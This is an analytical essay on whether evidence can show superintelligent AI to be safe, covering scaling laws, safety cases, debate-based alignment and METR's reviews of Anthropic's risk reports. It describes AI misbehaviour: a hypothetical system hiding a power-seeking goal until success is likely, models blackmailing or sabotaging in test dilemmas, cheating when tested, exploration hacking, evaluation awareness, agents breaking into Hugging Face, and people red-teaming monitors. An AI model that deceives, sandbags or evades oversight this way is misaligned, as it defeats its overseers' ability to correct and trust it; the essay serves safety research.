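Narrow systems could deliver some of the benefits people hope to get from superintelligence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers look for drugs, and similar tools might help to design materials or control fusion reactors. But finding a cure also involves choosing which disease mechanism to target, interpreting surprising results and running clinical trials. People would still do much of that work, so progress would probably be slower than with superintelligence. Narrow systems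 also would not give anyone a single system that can take over almost any job. And they can still be dangerous if misused, since a tool that designs medicines may be able to design poisons.

The boundary is also hard to maintain. If a developer connects a chemistry tool, a laboratory robot and a web browser to a program that plans which to use, the result may be a fairly general agent, even if each part has been approved. Evaluators would have to examine the combination as a new system.

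## Can safety be shown before the system exists?

Testing, inspection and supervision all require an existing system. The Statement on Superintelligence requires the evidence before the system is built, so if its signers mean this literally, they have ruled out the most direct evidence there could be. Drug regulators face a milder version of the problem. They forbid a company to sell a medicine until trials show it is safe, but they let the company make it and give it to a few dozen volunteers. But an uncontrollable superintelligence might cause its worst harm during the trial. Anyone who wants to lift the ban without taking that risk has to argue from weaker systems or from theory.

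### The first attempt that counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, think evidence from weaker systems will not be enough. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into the time before any AI could kill everyone or resist being changed, and the time after. Developers can fix their mistakes in the first period, but in the second the system must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Developers would therefore depend on methods they had never tested thoroughly "in the real conditions that matter" (Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

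Controlling a smarter-than-human AI has been compared to building space probes, which nobody can reach to repair. Yudkowsky describes two probe failures in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. NASA's Viking 1 lander could receive software updates from Earth. In November 1982, six years after it landed on Mars, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could never receive a correction. The Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that propellant vapours leaked past a valve during 11 months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but it couldn't reproduce those 11 months on the ground.

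The Viking case applies to corrigible AI, which also has a built-in way to receive corrections. If that mechanism breaks, nobody can use it to send the fix.

The comparison is partly encouraging. Viking 1 landed successfully and worked for six years, and AI developers can study a long series of intermediate models, whereas NASA had only one Mars Observer. But unlike a probe, an AI might look for ways around its developers' precautions. Yudkowsky writes in an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, that none of the difficulties would be impossible for ordinary science and engineering if they had a century to work on them.

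### Does evidence carry over in small steps?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, relies on a more hopeful assumption. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability grows fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. A flaw in a safety method should then show up first in a system only slightly more capable than earlier ones, and developers can fix it before going further. The plan can tolerate surprises if they are rare, affect only particular skills, and don't take a model from hopeless to reliable in one step. Ability could still rise very quickly if AI speeds up research, because the assumption is about growth relative to these inputs, not over time.

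The evidence for this is reasonably good. Researchers have predicted average scores on broad sets of tasks to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much computing power. Individual skills are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% correct in one step. Both cases they describe involved roughly tenfold or larger increases in the computing power used for training. They acknowledge that no theory rules out a jump. They also limit their plan to systems about as good as the top 1% of skilled adults and leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work, so they don't claim to provide the evidence that the Statement requires.

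Even if an AI system's abilities grew smoothly, its past good behaviour wouldn't prove that it would stay safe. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the Mars Observer, a probe that travelled continuously towards Mars and was still lost. Suppose a system has a hidden goal of gaining power but will try to seize it only if its chance of success is at least 80%. It behaves perfectly as that chance rises from 1% to 79%, then makes its attempt when the chance reaches 80%. Its behaviour changes suddenly even though its abilities grew gradually, and its clean record gives no warning of the change.

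The disagreement is therefore about whether dangerous tendencies appear in weaker systems in a form that people can recognise and repair. The optimistic hypothesis, stated in a plan called Bumpers on Anthropic's alignment blog, is that if an early AGI is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. Paul Christiano, quoted in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, makes the related point that having to succeed at the first critical attempt doesn't rule out learning beforehand. The book's website replies, in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, that warning signs don't help people who don't know what to do with them. Lawfare's review of the book lists what happens before the first superhuman system among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't settled.

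Developers could collect evidence on this with every new model. They would choose a safety method, write down how well they expect it to work on the next model, and apply it unchanged. If these predictions held for several generations, and new kinds of misbehaviour kept appearing first in mild forms, that would support the optimistic hypothesis. Any failure that nothing in the previous model had suggested would count against it.

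There is already some evidence both for and against the idea that weaker systems reveal how stronger ones will behave. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents would attack real systems, and it happened while they were still far too weak to take over the world. But Claude Fable 5.1's behavior gave little hint that the next version, Fable 5.2, would cheat far less when told it was being tested.

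### When a calculation was enough

Before testing an atomic bomb, physicists used calculations to settle whether it could end the world by igniting the atmosphere. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to make neighbouring nuclei fuse too. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, quickly calculated that this was incredibly unlikely. Emil Konopinski and others then studied it more thoroughly. Bethe recounted this in a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The best-known written version of the calculation dates from 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, but Bethe said the answer was clear before the test.

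The calculation compares how fast fusion heats the air with how fast hot electrons radiate energy. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The reaction can sustain itself only if, at some temperature, fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that every collision between two nuclei led to fusion.

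*The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) reports that even at 11 billion kelvins, fusion in the air would have supplied only a thousandth of the energy lost. Actual bombs reach tens of millions of kelvins. At about 110 billion kelvins, the margin shrank to roughly a factor of two, which the 1946 report called disquieting. But only a bomb far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air that much, and another kind of energy loss would then stop the reaction from spreading. The report still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

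The physicists could do this because they knew what air is made of, how strongly nuclei repel each other and how fast hot electrons radiate. This let them put an upper limit on the one important quantity they hadn't measured. The air also couldn't respond to their precautions. The question came down to a single comparison, and an error of a factor of 100 wouldn't have changed the answer at any temperature a bomb could reach. Keeping control of a superintelligence looks more like the problem facing the Mars Observer's engineers, who also understood the relevant physics very well but needed every valve and pipe to work.

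People often attach a probability to the Los Alamos story. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark and three students want a similar calculation done before anyone releases a superintelligence. It says that Arthur Compton approved the test after putting the odds at slightly less than one in three million, and Horgan gives the same figure. But the story comes from a 1959 magazine article by Pearl Buck, which Yiu quotes as saying "approximately three in one million", nine times as high. In Buck's account, this was the highest risk Compton would accept, and the calculated risk was slightly lower.

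Three in a million is therefore the better reading of the source, but the source is doubtful. Bethe wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton hadn't seen the calculations. So the Compton constant may be named after an estimate that nobody made. The physicists did have a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which other physicists could check.

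### Is there a comparable theory of AI?

The closest thing in AI is probably the scaling law. Shah and colleagues cite research showing that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve as computing power, data and model size increase by up to a millionfold. Developers can use such curves to predict how well a large model will do before training it.

But scaling laws are patterns that researchers found in data, and nobody can derive them from deeper principles the way physicists could derive the radiation losses. They also predict a network's loss rather than its behavior, and two networks with the same loss may respond quite differently to a stop order. No known law connects a network's size and training with what it would do if it had a chance to take over, and researchers have not agreed on a quantity whose gains and losses they could compare,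 as physicists did with energy.

Some limits apply to every system, however capable. No system can do more calculations than its chips allow or reliably guess a random 128-bit key. Engineers can use these limits when they design barriers. But the limits don't restrict what a system aims at, and a superintelligence could probably do enormous harm within them.

### What happens when training meets a new situation

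Without a theory, developers have to find out by experiment how far good behaviour carries over. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Anthropic models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. They placed the model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it took the harmful option in 22% of cases.

They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text.

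They then tried examples that looked quite unlike the test. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on them also cut the misbehaviour rate to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better on a separate automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

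Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than showing it good behaviour alone. Their results also show that a developer can train on near-copies of a test and get an excellent score without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate fell to almost zero, but in situations far from its training the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

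The effect of alignment training can also depend on a model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. Evidence that a method worked on one model may therefore not apply to another with different earlier training, even if the developer repeats the method exactly.

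These experiments show that training can carry over from one kind of situation to another, usually within a single model. To support a claim about superintelligence, it would have to carry over to a far more capable model, in situations where that model could win. Even within a single model, carry-over is unreliable. In the December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had published its better methods seven months earlier, so those methods have evidently not solved the problem.

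### Letting AI do the safety research

Many researchers hope that AI itself will solve the safety problems that remain. Shah and colleagues think AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety, because people couldn't otherwise keep up. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, suggests that developers may only need to make a roughly human-level AI trustworthy, and could then use it to work on the other problems. This approach is attractive because people can check a human-level system much better than a superintelligence.

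People would still have to check the research, and how well they could depends on the kind of result. A computer can check a formal proof, and other researchers can rerun an experiment or try a new auditing tool on models with planted aims. But if the AI argues that its safety method will keep working on a system 100 times more capable, nobody can test that claim before the system is built, and the decision to build it depends on the claim. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* adds that the more of the work people hand over to AI, the harder it is to tell whether the work is succeeding.

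AI systems could also produce safety research faster than people can check it. Suppose they produce 100 results a month and people can check 100. If output doubles every six months and checking capacity grows by 20% a year, then after two years there are 1,600 results a month and people can check 144 of them, or 9%. Other AI systems could check the rest, but they might miss the same errors as the systems that produced the results.

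Putting more effort into oversight doesn't necessarily help for long. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models a race between oversight and AI capability, with a fixed share of effort going to oversight and the rest to capability. In the model, whether oversight keeps up in the long run generally depends on the exponents that describe how each grows, not on the size of that share.

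Suppose, as a simpler example, that ability doubles every month and oversight doubles every two months. Oversight would then lose half its strength relative to ability every two months. If a company put in enough extra effort to make its oversight five times as good at every point, that relative strength would fall back to what it was before the extra effort in less than five months.

These are mathematical exercises, not forecasts, and they assume that the company never changes the share. It could instead stop making its systems more capable until oversight caught up. That option seems more pressing since METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

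### One step at a time

In staged development, nobody may build the next system until evidence from the last one justifies it. Before each step, the developer would state how much more capable the new system should be, predict how it will behave and how well the safety methods will work, and name the results that would lead the developer to stop development. Outsiders would compare the predictions with the actual results before allowing another step.

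Smaller steps should make the predictions more accurate. The most dramatic gains that Shah and colleagues describe came with roughly tenfold or larger increases in training computation. A rule might therefore limit each increase to a factor of 1.8, which would split a tenfold increase into four steps. The rule would also have to limit measured ability, because computation is an incomplete measure of progress. By one estimate that Shah and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. Users also find ways to get more out of a model after its release.

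A compulsory wait between steps wouldn't be enough by itself. Li, Gao and colleagues show that in a model of self-improving AI, any fixed delay before an improvement takes effect prevents ability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but ability can still grow at an ever-increasing rate. The delay is useful only if people use it to gather evidence and are prepared to stop when the evidence is bad.

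Proceeding in stages can't provide nearly as much confidence as Russell's limit would require. If a safety method worked as predicted on ten generations of models in a row, and each counted as an independent trial, evaluators could be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than 26% of generations. The next generation would also be more capable than any already tested. Eventually one generation would be the first that could take over if it tried, and its developers might not know which one.

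A long run of accurate predictions, together with a good explanation of why the methods work, could still be a sensible reason to take one more small step, but not to skip several. A ban that requires evidence from a superintelligence can never end unless someone breaks it. If the ban accepts evidence from earlier stages instead, someone will eventually have to take the critical step without direct evidence that it is safe.

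## Can imperfect evidence add up to a safety case, and who checks it?

Every kind of evidence considered so far has gaps, so a developer who wanted permission to take the next step would have to combine several kinds. Engineers in other fields combine evidence in a safety case. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

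### From one claim to many

A safety case starts with a single claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to settle. Suppose a developer claims that a model running in 5,000 copies in its own data centres will halt when ordered to and won't obstruct the order. This is true if four narrower claims are true:

- The software that runs the copies stops them all within a minute of a valid order.
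- No copy runs anywhere else.
- The model can't alter the stop software or the logs.
- The model doesn't mislead its operators into withholding the order.

Engineers might prove the claims about the stop software mathematically, and they could audit the network for stray copies of the model. They would have only tests and inspection of the model's internals to show that it doesn't mislead anyone. The whole case also rests on assumptions, such as that the chips work as the proof supposes and that nobody has stolen an operator's credentials. The developer also has to explain why each piece of evidence supports its sub-claim. For example, honest reports in 10,000 simulated emergencies are good evidence of honesty only if the model couldn't tell that the emergencies were simulated.

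The overall claim holds only if all four sub-claims are true, so doubts about them add up. If evaluators are 95% confident in each, and the doubts are unrelated, they can be only about 81% confident in the overall claim. They also can't be more confident in it than in the weakest sub-claim. If they are 70% confident that the model won't mislead its operators, no proof about the stop software can raise their overall confidence above 70%.

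*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer might build such a case for AI. The developer defines the whole system and its setting, lists the outcomes it has to rule out, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the system into parts, such as one model with its monitor, and argues that no part could cause any of those outcomes alone. Finally, it looks for ways in which several parts could cause one together. This last step is easy to neglect, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face got as far as they did partly by sharing what they found.

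Clymer and colleagues' example of an acceptable risk is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period of use. If that period is a year, that risk is 100,000 times Russell's limit. But they count events with thousands of deaths as catastrophes, and recommend lower limits for worse outcomes.

### Four grounds for calling a system safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make into four types:

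- Inability: the system couldn't cause the harm even if nobody restrained it. Experts list ways in which it might, design stand-in tasks that should be no harder, and train the model to do them. If it still fails, it presumably can't do the real thing either.
- Control, in the narrow sense of containment: the system could do harm if unrestrained, but it can't get past its monitors and restrictions. Evaluators assume that it tries as hard as it can.
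- Trustworthiness: the system could do harm, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers judge the system to be safe, and they are at least as reliable as human experts.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as their systems improve. Neither of the first two is promising for a superintelligence, which could use strategies that people can't think of. A trustworthiness argument has to show that the system won't misbehave in rare situations and isn't waiting for a good opportunity to do so. Clymer and colleagues think this will probably take fundamental research advances.

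Deferring to an AI adviser still requires somebody to show first that the adviser is trustworthy. Companies have nevertheless begun to ask AI for its opinion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models.

### A safety case built on debate

The most detailed attempt at a trustworthiness argument is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. It describes a hypothetical, slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another runs in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take people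 a week or two, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

The company trains the system by having two copies debate, with a simulated human judge deciding who won. The argument that this makes the system safe has four main claims:

| Claim | Main evidence needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters have learned to play about as well as they can | A proof that good play is feasible, signs that training has levelled off, and a guarantee that neither debater is holding back | Nobody knows how to get the guarantee |
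| Playing well means answering correctly | A proof that a short debate gives nearly the same result as an exhaustive one, and trials of human judges | Nobody has shown that small errors along the way leave the result unchanged |
| The system keeps answering correctly in use | Records showing that developers retrain it often enough | This works only where a few errors do little harm |
| A few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of the setting and its security | The system must not be extremely superhuman |

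The guarantee in the first row is necessary because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward. A debater might never use a counterargument that it could produce and that exposes its own kind of error, so training would never reinforce it. The scores would then level off, and training would look finished. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a guarantee a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score hardly drops, that is some evidence that it wasn't withholding arguments. But the opponent comes from the same model and might withhold arguments too.

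For the second claim, people can't check the system's answers directly, which is why they need debate. Buhl and colleagues instead compare a debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and has a judge assess each one. The full procedure would be impractical to run, but a single debate between excellent debaters might predict its result, much as one game of Go indicates who is the better player. The judges still have to be right about the small points that reach them, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Experiments by Carro and colleagues also suggest it will be hard, since human judges picked the true statement only 57.6% of the time after a debate.

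To keep the system honest in use, the developers would go on holding debates about its work and retraining it on the results. With a perfect training objective, its total shortfall compared with an aligned system would then grow at most in proportion to

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the largest loss any single decision can cause, k is the delay before retraining, and T is the total number of steps. If the system runs four times as long, the limit on total loss only doubles, so the limit on average loss per step halves. But if one decision could lose everything, ρ is so large that the limit gives no useful assurance.

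The fourth claim therefore supports much of the third. Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as if the system had chosen it to do as much damage as possible. If the system takes 10,000 actions in a run and could do unacceptable harm with 50 bad ones, its error rate must stay below 0.5%. If one bad action were enough, even an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean an average of one disaster per run.

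For the system that Buhl and colleagues describe, the first claim is the weakest, because nobody knows how to obtain the most important evidence for it. They say that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. For a superintelligence, the fourth claim would be at least as weak. An offline data centre can perhaps tolerate some errors by a system a little more capable than its users. It is much harder to think of a setting that could tolerate errors by a system far more capable than its users, especially if they read its papers and act on them.

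### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of what it involves. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and update it until the product is retired. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test flights ended without a crash.

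They also find mistakes in method. In one published example, the researchers attach evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators read the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. The idea comes from an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Feakins and colleagues object that the inquiry meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

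Some of the work they criticise already partly addresses their concerns. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep monitoring a system in use and to revoke its certificate if the case no longer holds. They also note that developers could adapt the proposed method to training decisions. In the debate sketch, the central evidence is a theory of how training shapes the system. Anthropic's August report includes an argument about its models' particular training and describes a review that takes place before the company uses a model internally.

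Aircraft engineers know which decisions make a plane safe, but AI developers often don't know which training decisions make a model controllable, as Anthropic's uneven results with alignment training show. This is a harder problem for the critics, because starting the safety case earlier wouldn't supply that knowledge. An earlier start would still leave a record of which dangers the developer considered, what it changed as a result, and which warnings it set aside. OpenAI could have used such a record in July 2026, when the leaders handling a security problem didn't know the significance of what a team had noticed in May.

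### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published risk reports that resemble safety cases, and METR has reviewed several of them. The first covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and other material, and agreed that the risk was at that level. It also warned that its review method would not withstand a developer who tried to game it.

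Anthropic published its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026 and again gave METR an unredacted version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but should have added some analysis.

In May METR judged another document much less favourably. This was the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, which covers the danger that AI speeds up AI development so much that people can't keep up. METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's own research had also shown how badly people answer such questions.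 In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all the work itself. This was an error in the argument that better data wouldn't have fixed. A developer can show convincingly that AI can't replace its researchers and still be wrong to conclude that progress won't accelerate. Much of the evidence was also internal to Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions private research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, which readers of the public report could see only in summary.

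METR employees have also tried to defeat some of the protections that these arguments rely on. METR's *Updates* describes two such exercises. In March, one employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. This kind of check is more informative than reading a report, because the reviewers produce their own evidence and the developer can't choose what they find. The results also suggest caution about any safety case that depends on monitoring, because if one or two people can find new weaknesses in three weeks, thousands of copies of a capable model probably can too.

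### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, was a pilot study of misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. METR tested internal models, read their chains of thought and reviewed non-public evidence, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The report organised its findings around the agents' means, motive and opportunity. Under Clymer and colleagues' four types of argument, a lack of means would support an inability argument, a lack of motive a trustworthiness argument, and a lack of opportunity a containment argument.

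METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish. METR says that, apart from exceptions it points out, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell roughly how much is missing, but not what it is.

METR acknowledges a more serious limit: a company could leave the exercise silently. If companies that expect bad findings drop out, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is, however carefully METR assesses those that stay. The study also covered only 16 February to 16 March, before agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and findings about the models of that period can't show how newer ones will behave.

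### Adding up the August report

Anthropic's second risk report covers February to July 2026. According to ai.rud.is' summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also found that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for 11 months, and revised an earlier rating as a result. It kept the rating for automated research at "low" but was less sure of it, because its models did so well on its best tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

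The misalignment section is an example of imperfect evidence that is meant to add up. One of its eight claims is that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four weaker statements. Experience with its earlier models and the results of its alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with deliberately adversarial training, and the particular training these models received, each make it "somewhat unlikely".

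Weak evidence can legitimately add up this way. Suppose the four findings are independent, and each is three times as likely with a sound model as with a misaligned one. Starting from even odds, the four together raise the odds that the model is sound to 81 to 1, which leaves a 1.2% chance of misalignment. But suppose three of the findings depend on tests that a misaligned model would usually recognise and pass. If each of those three is then only 1.1 times as likely with a sound model, the odds are 4 to 1, and the chance of misalignment is 20%.

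Anthropic lists, among the limitations at the end of the report, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If it is, that could weaken several of the supporting arguments at once. Reviewers can learn a lot by supposing, in turn, that each assumption behind more than one argument is false and working out how much of the case is left.

In October METR published a brief review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It relies solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing.

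### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report also said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR had read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

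The public sentence may have been true, since 1.97 is less than two. But Anthropic's policy treated the acceleration as dramatic once it reached two, so readers would naturally have assumed the company was safely below that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody could have discovered the understatement from the public report alone.

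### How fast is Anthropic moving?

On the same day, METR published its own estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

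The evidence that outsiders can see rests on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Anthropic's models climbed this index about 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the tasks were, the estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

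With other developers' models included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight, which is consistent with its criticism of the earlier survey. A researcher who prepares an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week may still have to wait for a large training run before learning anything.

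METR's access to unreleased models' scores strengthened the evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only public models could still argue that one unusually good model had caused a single jump. That explanation is much harder to defend when the internal models are included. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The evidence could therefore have come out the other way, and METR was willing to change its mind.

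Yet almost nobody else can check METR's estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to hold back details that might help its competitors speed up. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", so for most other people the estimate is closer to an assertion by a trustworthy expert than to the demonstration METR saw.

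Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research might help competitors do the same and make the danger worse. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. But Anthropic could withhold the details from competitors and still share them with governments. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

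### What happens when a company reaches its threshold

Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, a model crosses the threshold for dramatic acceleration when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI and not, for example, more computing power (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

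METR's measurements couldn't settle this. The main interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes values above and below two, and choosing a different earlier period would change the ratio. When Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, it relied on the half of its rule that concerns expectations, and not "on what we have observed from current models", in the words of its amended filing.

A precautionary rule should work this way, because the next model may arrive before a company has a clear measurement. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic could have declared the threshold met in August or waited until the following spring, and outsiders would have struggled to show that either date was wrong. A rule based on METR's estimate, or on the upper end of its interval, would have left the company less discretion.

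On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the development of Astra after internal tests found significant progress in programming and cybersecurity. OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) made a stronger claim in its headline, that the model had crossed this threshold. Under the framework OpenAI published in 2025, a model at the critical level needs safeguards during development, not only before release.

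OpenAI was in effect admitting that it could no longer rely on its inability argument, and it treated that as reason enough to act without proof that the danger was real. Companies would benefit from weak tests if they had to add safeguards only after a model was proven dangerous, because weak tests rarely prove anything. Requiring safeguards unless companies can rule out the danger makes weak tests count against them. But OpenAI still designed the tests, interpreted the results and decided when to resume.

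### What an independent checker needs

In September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as its employees. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees got company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

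Such access matters because an evaluator who is there every day can notice things the company didn't think to report. Even so, Anthropic could turn down individual requests during the acceleration study, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Holding several companies' secrets also makes an evaluator a target for attackers. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

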